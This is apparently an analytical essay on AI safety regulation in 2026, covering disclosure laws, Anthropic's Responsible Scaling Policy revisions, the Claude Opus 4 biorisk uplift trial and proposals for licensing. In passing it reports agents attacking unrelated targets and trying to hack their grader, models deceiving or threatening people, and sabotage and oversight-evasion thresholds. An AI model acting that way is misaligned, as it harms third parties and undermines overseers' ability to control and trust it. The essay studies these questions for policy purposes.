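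The two events that most changed the debate in 2026 became public in other ways. Anthropic announced what its model Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach. It is not clear that the breach by OpenAI's agent was a "critical safety incident" under California's definition, which mainly covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. Nobody was hurt in the breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category might apply, but a company's lawyers could argue that it does not. If they were right, the law would not cover the clearest early sign of danger so far, even though it was meant to detect such signs.

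California has nevertheless begun to move beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and emergency response. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls the standards mandatory. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the official aim was to close a "gap" in federal oversight. That gap is a reason to act, but California did not learn of it from its disclosure filings.

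### Has Anthropic moved with the evidence?

People who argue for disclosure first are promising to support stricter rules when the evidence warrants them. Anthropic has stated its position often enough since 2024 that others can check whether it has kept that promise.

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. Its argument relied mostly on how fast models were improving. In a year, the best models had gone from solving about 2% of the real programming problems in one test to solving 49%. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, the best score had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the 81.2% of human experts. The company admitted that a frontier model still gave only slightly more help with weapons than existing software and the internet did, but said this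 extra help was growing rapidly.

In 2024, Anthropic proposed going further than disclosure. It warned that a company under a pure transparency law "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It therefore wanted regulators to push companies towards effective plans, perhaps by specifying which dangers a plan must address or what standard it must meet.

By the end of the eighteen months, in spring 2026, California and New York had passed transparency laws but Congress had not. Anthropic had supported both state laws, though neither sets the kind of standard it had proposed in 2024. So Anthropic was asking for less while the models became more capable. In his June essay, Amodei attributes the choice of transparency to uncertainty about what form the risks would take, but he also writes that such measures were not enough and "have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic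 seems to have retreated more because of politics than because of evidence.

In 2026 the company moved in the other direction. In the June essay, Amodei argued that the discovery of Mythos Preview's capabilities had made the risk to computer systems undeniable, and that it was time for binding rules. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground if they fail safety tests.

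The details are in a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers:

- biological weapons;
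- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. A government agency could fine a company, stop it from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic offered several ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

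This proposal was broader than the new evidence. Mythos Preview had shown a danger in cybersecurity. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind, yet the power to block models would cover all four dangers. Compulsory testing is easy to defend on his principles because it gathers evidence. The power to block models is harder to reconcile with limiting rules to well-supported risks. But the agency could use that power only if the company broke the testing and reporting rules or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, so it might be used narrowly despite its broad scope.

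Three months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

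The breach was observed, while the forecast was Amodei's own extrapolation from it. He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others were calling for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to assess risks before training a model, not just before releasing it, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

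Anthropic therefore passes the test for 2026, when each major step followed new evidence that outsiders could identify, but it does less well for earlier years. The pace of the changes is also awkward for anyone who hopes to put the approach into law, since Amodei asked for more only three months after Anthropic published its June framework.

### Companies report what they look for

A company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability has no result to disclose. California lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, and it can fine a developer for breaking its published plan but not for publishing a weak one. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He suspects that a company can write one document for the law and another "for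 real", and he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and Mondaq's February guide lists "discover" among the terms the act leaves undefined. OpenAI reportedly learned of its agent's attack from the victim. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, so it may look safer.

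Employees could correct some of this, because they often know what the company has chosen not to examine. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection.

Supporters can reply that these are reasons to improve disclosure rules, not to abandon disclosure. Illinois has already added auditors, but they mainly check whether a company complies with the act and has sound internal controls, so they could approve a company that faithfully follows a poor plan. Anthropic's June proposal would do more, because the evaluator would have access to the most capable models and give its own view of the danger. The evaluators Amodei called for in September would work inside the company with much the same access as employees, so they could notice problems that nobody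 had thought to report. These arrangements would produce better evidence than a transparency law, but they cost more and intrude further.

### An interested party

Many critics distrust the proposal because it comes from Anthropic. They worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Companies can do this with rules heavy enough to keep competitors out or light enough to change nothing, and critics accuse Anthropic of both.

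In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A harsher conservative opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), alleges that the outside auditors would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic and its associates.

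This is a fairly weak objection to transparency laws. The heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and a few companies of similar size, and start-ups with little revenue are exempt from most of them. Anthropic's June framework would also bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. It suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and randomly assigning highly rated ones to companies.

The objection is stronger against the call to slow down, because if every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that the plan might also require the US government to let AI companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Antitrust law exists partly because competitors who agree to produce less usually benefit at their customers' expense. A government could reasonably accept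 the safety argument but still refuse to let the companies write the agreement themselves.

Some evidence also supports the opposite charge, that companies prefer light rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the state's legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have set a high bar for blocking a model, only months after the company proposed a broader power.

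Outsiders can check how much of Amodei's case depends on trusting him, even though they can't determine his motives. In January it depended on trust quite heavily, because the main figures on biological uplift came from Anthropic's own tests. By September, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, and the breach had involved a rival's models and an independent victim. The part of his argument that rests on this later evidence is equally strong whatever his motives are.

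### Too little, and no agreed trigger

*On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's response to Amodei's January essay, argues that Amodei described a danger to everyone alive and then asked for very little. This is the opposite of the complaint that Amodei exaggerates. Mowshowitz accepts that surgical intervention is almost always wise, provided it is sufficient, but objects that Anthropic had used the same language against proposals that were already narrow, including SB 1047. He thought transparency was a fine place to start, but wanted to know where Anthropic would go next. He also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses the industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company building something that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't, instead of demanding proof that it will.

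Anthropic answered part of this within five months by proposing binding tests and a power to block models. Its record on SB 1047 is also more mixed than Mowshowitz suggests, since in October 2024 it said it was positive about the bill overall. Stewart's point is harder to answer, because Amodei's approach assumes that the state must justify a restriction before imposing it. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could be irreversible has little reason to accept that assumption.

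Mowshowitz's question about the next step exposes a more practical weakness. In January, Amodei said stricter laws should follow when society reached "clearer thresholds of risk", but he did not say what the thresholds were. In June he announced that the risks were "clearly here". Readers of the January essay could not have predicted which test result or incident would convince him. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could use the same words to claim every year that the evidence was not yet strong enough.

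Striking evidence can sometimes bring people to the same conclusion even when they haven't agreed beforehand what finding would justify a binding rule. Frazier called for compulsory vetting a month before Amodei did, largely because of the same advances in cyber capability. But Kapoor and Narayanan had also considered those advances and still put defence ahead of restrictions. Without an agreed standard, each of them could claim to be following the evidence.

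Amodei hesitates to adopt the obvious remedy of writing the thresholds down before the results come in, because Anthropic has tried this in its own policy and repeatedly found that lines that seemed important in advance looked silly later.

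## The case for deciding in advance what each finding will trigger

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on thresholds written in advance, even if those thresholds may look silly later. An optimist and a pessimist can argue for years about whether AI will ever guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They can still agree now that a company whose model could do it should not sell access until it can stop customers from using it that way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. The pessimist expects such a promise to bring in costly safeguards soon,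 while the optimist expects it to require little more than some testing.

In the same month, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar for governments. It called for a "blueprint" that would map possible conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence before a government adopted any policy that committed it heavily. But they thought people could make progress on how to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, without first agreeing on how likely the attacks were. Narayanan, who is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe, was one of the seventeen co-authors.

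*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the plan's milestones, which include taxonomies of risks and of policy interventions, as "unworkably vague". The criticism is fair, because the proposal never matches a specific finding to a policy response. The group's 2025 follow-up, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, at least sorts the risks, listing AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with only partial evidence, on which expert predictions differ widely. A conditional plan is most useful for these risks, because policymakers can respond to an already obvious harm without one.

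Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. It argued that sceptics who ask for evidence-based rules should name the evidence that would satisfy them. If they refuse, others may reasonably suspect that they want no rules at all.

### Taking one commitment apart

Karnofsky's main example is chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, if it can advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person would have a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance would be one above 10%. Without such details, two honest testers could study the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

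Then someone has to test for it. The ideal test would be an uplift trial in which people like this tried to build the real weapon, but nobody can run one, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers might work with a harmless pathogen that presents similar difficulties. A human expert might play a future AI over chat, which would show where in the process advice helps and whether the danger is real. The cheapest substitute is a set of exam questions.

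Easy tests are useful only when a model fails them. A model that fails a virology exam is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus, but one that passes may still be useless at the laboratory bench. These tests therefore become much less useful as models improve. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model does well even on that, he thinks its developer should assume a strong possibility of danger, because no better test remains.

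Tests can miss abilities, so the commitment also needs a safety margin that makes the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest the threshold is near. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict with confidence how far away a threshold was.

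In Karnofsky's example, the safeguards must reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Each safeguard is of little use without the other, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training. Outside specialists can test the protection against misuse by trying to defeat it, and certify it only if they fail. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should not publish the weights of a model above the threshold, though Karnofsky leaves that question unsettled because open models have large benefits.

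If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release or even store the model. In practice, it would have to stop training when the warning signs appeared. This is the most demanding clause, and without it the commitment is only a promise to try hard.

Karnofsky would reserve such commitments for dangers that could do enormous damage. He looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to build, since a developer can adopt a cheap one straight away. AI-assisted fraud drops out because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the early cases. His six candidates are:

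- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- raising a moderately funded state weapons programme to the standard of the best experts;
- making professional persuasion far more effective for the money spent;
- raising a moderately funded state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
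- automating research on AI itself, or greatly accelerating it.

He thought the case for the two cyber thresholds was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. In 2026, the alarming evidence appeared first in cybersecurity.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

The best-documented use of such a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

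The main test was an uplift trial, described in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Claude group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had concluded beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, so the model passed this test.

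Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the danger out, which was reasonable given such small groups and scores that varied by 13 points either way. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that the upper line was five times 25%, or 125%, so no group could have reached it unless the scale went above 100%. Anthropic did not say whether it did.

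The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.83 and 0.72, where a score below 0.5 would have ruled out the danger and a score above 0.8 pointed towards ASL-3. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. It could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some steps, but also saw it make errors that would have stopped many attackers.

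The outcome depended on how the policy treated uncertainty. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed the higher standard if it reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The same results would not have triggered the higher standard under a rule that required proof of danger.

Anthropic therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections while it continued to investigate whether the model needed them. Classifiers blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and monitored conversations for attempts that had succeeded. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, stealing them over a slow connection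 would take a long time and might be noticed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these safeguards were ready because, after launching its previous model, the company had decided to build them without yet knowing whether the next one would require them.

Ho and Berg compared eight developers' biological tests and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the possibility either. A legislature would be unlikely to impose such safeguards on evidence this mixed. An earlier commitment was enough to trigger them because it had already settled how to treat uncertain results.

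Anthropic's control over the rule is less reassuring. The company wrote the threshold, set the lines, ran most of the tests and reached the verdict. On 14 May 2025, the month in which the ASL-3 standard first applied, it also narrowed the security requirement. The standard had already exempted Anthropic from having to withstand highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, but a company that can edit a requirement just before it takes effect is not tightly bound by it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that such plans remained voluntary because the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI.

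### How the promises have fared

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks in their laws.

The early versions from the three leading developers differed most in how firmly they tied safeguards to findings. In 2024, OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would not release a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place, or continue developing one that scored above "high". Anthropic attached a set of safeguards to each threshold and promised to pause if it could not provide them. Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If those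 safeguards were late, it said it would put the model on hold or adopt further precautions.

Developers also varied in how many biological evaluations they reported. When Ho and Berg compared them in June 2025, Anthropic had reported ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI had reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind's evaluations were even less comprehensive. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

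By its own account, Anthropic followed the terms of its policy fairly well in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A more serious difficulty appeared in February 2026. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for models that could automate AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold.

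Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, a complete rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, withdrew that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

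Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's plan regardless of competitors | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
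| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Being able to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong case that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
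| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' behaviour, and submit reports to outside review | Make a strong case covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most serious dangers. For models that could help design new weapons, it recommends defences against well-funded teams, but its own plan relies on the kind of protections it first built against less capable attackers. On sabotage, it recommends that developers show their models are safe, but it firmly commits only to reporting how safe its own models are. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations on sabotage and known weapons.

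Some of Anthropic's duties do not depend on what its rivals do. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose a similar one. If it goes ahead largely because others would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. It has also promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations in certain situations where it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. But its goals for better safeguards are public targets rather than hard commitments. Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers models above the AI-research threshold and leaves out important information.

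Anthropic now says it cannot specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This change is more fundamental than the one concerning competition, which received most of the attention. The recommendations call for a convincing argument instead of a predetermined response. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. The original appeal of if-then commitments was that people would decide on the tests and safeguards before they knew whom the decision would hurt.

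GovAI concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's change to the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both judgements can be correct. Anthropic may have been right that it could not keep its promises, and if so, people should not have relied on them.

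### Vague lines, moving lines and missing lines

Critics had warned that the thresholds were too vague to test. Karnofsky himself noted in 2024 that phrases in the company frameworks such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left testers a lot of room for interpretation. The Opus 4 decision suggests that besides precise thresholds, a policy needs to say who bears the burden of doubt. The model scored below Anthropic's precise threshold, but the company still acted because its policy put that burden on the developer. Under the opposite default, it could have used the same result to justify doing nothing.

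A related complaint is that people move the threshold whenever a model approaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the commitments a cautious person would have written in 2020. One trigger for a pause might have been an AI that appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, and nobody paused. The exercise is a little unfair because the triggers were chosen in hindsight. Researchers have also learned that some early warning signs mean less than they seemed to. But when a company revises its own threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or found the old threshold inconvenient. It would help if a revision applied only to models whose training began after the company announced it.

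Some dangers have no threshold. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers cyberattacks, although the law Anthropic had proposed a month earlier did. Anthropic says that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that other measures deal with other risks. Still, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, and its thresholds did not cover the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, which had persuaded Amodei that binding rules were due.

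Karnofsky expected omissions like this. He replies that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Such security does protect against theft, but it does little about a developer running its own model carelessly. Karnofsky also accepts that these commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

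### Putting the triggers into law

Anthropic said it weakened its promise because of competition. Law can address that problem in a way a company cannot, because if every developer must meet the same requirement, none loses customers by complying. Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to hold against large commercial opportunities. He thought companies should try them out first, and that after about two years, which would have been the autumn of 2026, regulators might be able to build on the ones that proved practical. Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to judge all relevant developers' safety arguments.

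In 2024, Transformer described three ways to enforce the commitments. Companies could make them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer favored the second, because legislating only after a model had crossed a threshold might take another 24 months, and nobody yet knew enough to put particular thresholds into law. California and New York have roughly followed this approach, which lets a company replace a burdensome promise with a weaker one.

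The case for having governments write at least one commitment is stronger than it was. The threshold for helping novices with biological weapons has been in use since 2025 and has a known set of safeguards, which one large developer has operated under for more than a year. A law could require a developer either to apply these safeguards or to show that its model is well below the threshold, with someone other than the developer judging the evidence. Legislators would have much less to copy if they wrote a rule on sabotage by AI systems. They would also have to keep any statutory threshold up to date, which is harder than revising a company policy.

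A national law does not bind foreign developers. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments might contain an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies, but it lets the least careful company release all the others from their commitments. *There is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong post, instead proposes writing the triggers into a treaty among the most powerful nations, which would have an interest in checking one another's compliance.

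### What would show that triggers work

The strongest evidence would come from a company that found its model had reached a threshold, reported that the required safeguard was not ready, and held the model back while a competitor released a similar one. The Opus 4 decision did not test this, because the safeguards were ready in time. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 comes closer, but Amodei announced it as part of a general call to slow down, not as the result of a threshold in the company's policy.

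It would also help to know whether different testers reach the same verdict when they apply the same threshold to the same model. If two out of three independent evaluators disagreed with the developer, the threshold would be too loose to put into law. At present the public can rarely even compare companies. Ho and Berg point out that OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody could say how it would have scored in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial.

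Later, better studies could check earlier risk assessments. Anthropic has funded longer research on how much laboratory skill matters. If that research showed that a model the company had cleared gave novices substantial practical help, the safety margin was too small. If it showed that models well above the threshold gave almost no help, the company should raise the threshold and drop some safeguards, which it said in 2025 it might do. Sceptics would have good reason to trust the system more after seeing a company or regulator relax its requirements in this way even once.

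## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

A trigger written in advance does nothing until someone runs the right test and reports the result. If nobody runs the test, or if the first clear sign is a disaster, the safeguard comes too late. People who would act before the evidence is complete therefore want some rules to apply from the start, though they disagree widely about which ones. The mildest proposals are for rules meant mainly to produce evidence. Others would make developers show that a model is safe before they release it, and a bill now in Congress would ban the most powerful systems.

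### Rules that produce evidence

The fullest argument for rules that produce evidence is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Krueger of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They consider evidence indispensable, but argue that governments can demand so much of it that they never pass the rules that would have supplied it.

Supporters of early action argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and then fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about an ethnic group, but subtler biases in the ideas it associates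 with that group tend to remain after the training. Harms that have not yet happened leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had helped people discount safety warnings.

Many of the people who produce the evidence also have ties to the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Another study cited in the paper found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had worked for a big technology company or received funding from one.

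The paper's main contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will improve that understanding.

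The harm an imperfect rule does depends on what the rule requires. Training computation is a poor measure of danger, so using it to decide which models to forbid would lead to serious mistakes. If the law only required companies to register large models, the typical mistake would be some unnecessary paperwork.

The distinction between rules about process and bans is less clear in practice. If a law requires an outside body to test every frontier model before release, and the tests take three months, the law also bans each model for three months.

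The paper sets out 15 goals, none of which depends on a particular theory of how AI will cause harm. They can be grouped by what they would achieve.

| Purpose | Regulatory goals |
|---|---|
| Build expertise in government | Create institutes that study risks and evaluate systems |
| Know which models exist | Register frontier models, including those used only inside a company; document their basic features and intended behaviour; document computing resources |
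| Find out what could go wrong | Require internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, and reports on how people use models after release |
| Learn what developers do about it | Require reports on plans to reduce risk, on security measures and on shutdown procedures |
| Make the documents matter | Give the authorities full copies and the public redacted ones; let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers; protect whistleblowers |
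| Trace harm when it happens | Label AI-generated content; require incident reports |

Most of these goals forbid very little. For example, a developer would have to document whether it has a procedure for shutting down its models, so a company without one could comply by admitting it. The paper relies on embarrassment and lawsuits to push companies to take precautions. At present, lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent may later read the document to a jury. If every developer had to keep such records, companies would no longer gain an advantage by staying silent, and a court could ask why one company had skipped a precaution that its competitors took.

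In February 2025, no country in the paper's comparison gave courts that power. The European Union had at least partly adopted the other 14 goals. China had ten, including one that was only proposed, and South Korea had eight. Brazil had proposed six but enacted none. The United States had a government institute and two partial proposals, while Canada and the United Kingdom each had only an institute. American state laws have since filled some of the gaps.

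The paper argues that the requirements would not be too burdensome, because leading developers had already promised to meet the most expensive ones, such as risk assessments. Critics fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules later. The paper replies that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is right in principle, but a frightening incident can lead legislators to conclude more than the evidence supports.

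This position now differs very little from the case for disclosure first. The paper had criticised an earlier proposal by Bommasani and colleagues, who had moved close to this position by July 2025.

### The tobacco and fossil-fuel cases

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also makes a historical argument about motives, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It describes how industries in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change funded research to cast doubt on the danger, then told the public the science was too uncertain to justify action.

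The paper prints three unattributed quotations and asks readers to guess their sources, to show how familiar the language is. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

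The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it gives only limited support for acting early, because people also ask for more evidence when a danger is imaginary, and those requests are rarely quoted later. The state of the science was also different. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for proof that largely existed. In 2024, NTIA had found no comparable evidence about AI and biological weapons.

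The cases are better evidence about who should hold the information. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company play down the risks of smoking and later broke with it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". He had seen how a company can exploit that demand when it controls much of the research. Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage, whatever their intentions, because they decide which internal tests to run.

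The paper also casts suspicion on *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of the article's seventeen authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these affiliations, but they do not make the article's argument wrong, and people who work for AI companies have also signed appeals for much stricter rules.

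### Making developers show that a model is safe

Process rules let a developer release a model whose safety nobody has established. A licensing system shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under ordinary law, the government or an injured person must show that a product is dangerous, but a company that needs a licence must show that it has met a standard before it can release a model. So when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a licensing system keeps it off the market, while ordinary law allows its sale.

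*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though individual authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. They wrote that existing models did not yet appear capable of posing severe risks to public safety, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation could.

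"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) gave three reasons for not waiting: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. The paper defined frontier models as those that *could* have sufficiently dangerous abilities, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them. It acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a statute.

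They wanted public bodies and others to set safety standards that could change quickly, and regulators to have much more information about what companies were building. To enforce the standards, they considered giving a regulator power to punish violations, or requiring licences to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. Under the minimum standards, a developer would assess each model's dangerous abilities and how well people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. Depending on the results, the developer would release the model freely, release it with safeguards or keep it back. It would repeat the assessment if new information emerged later.

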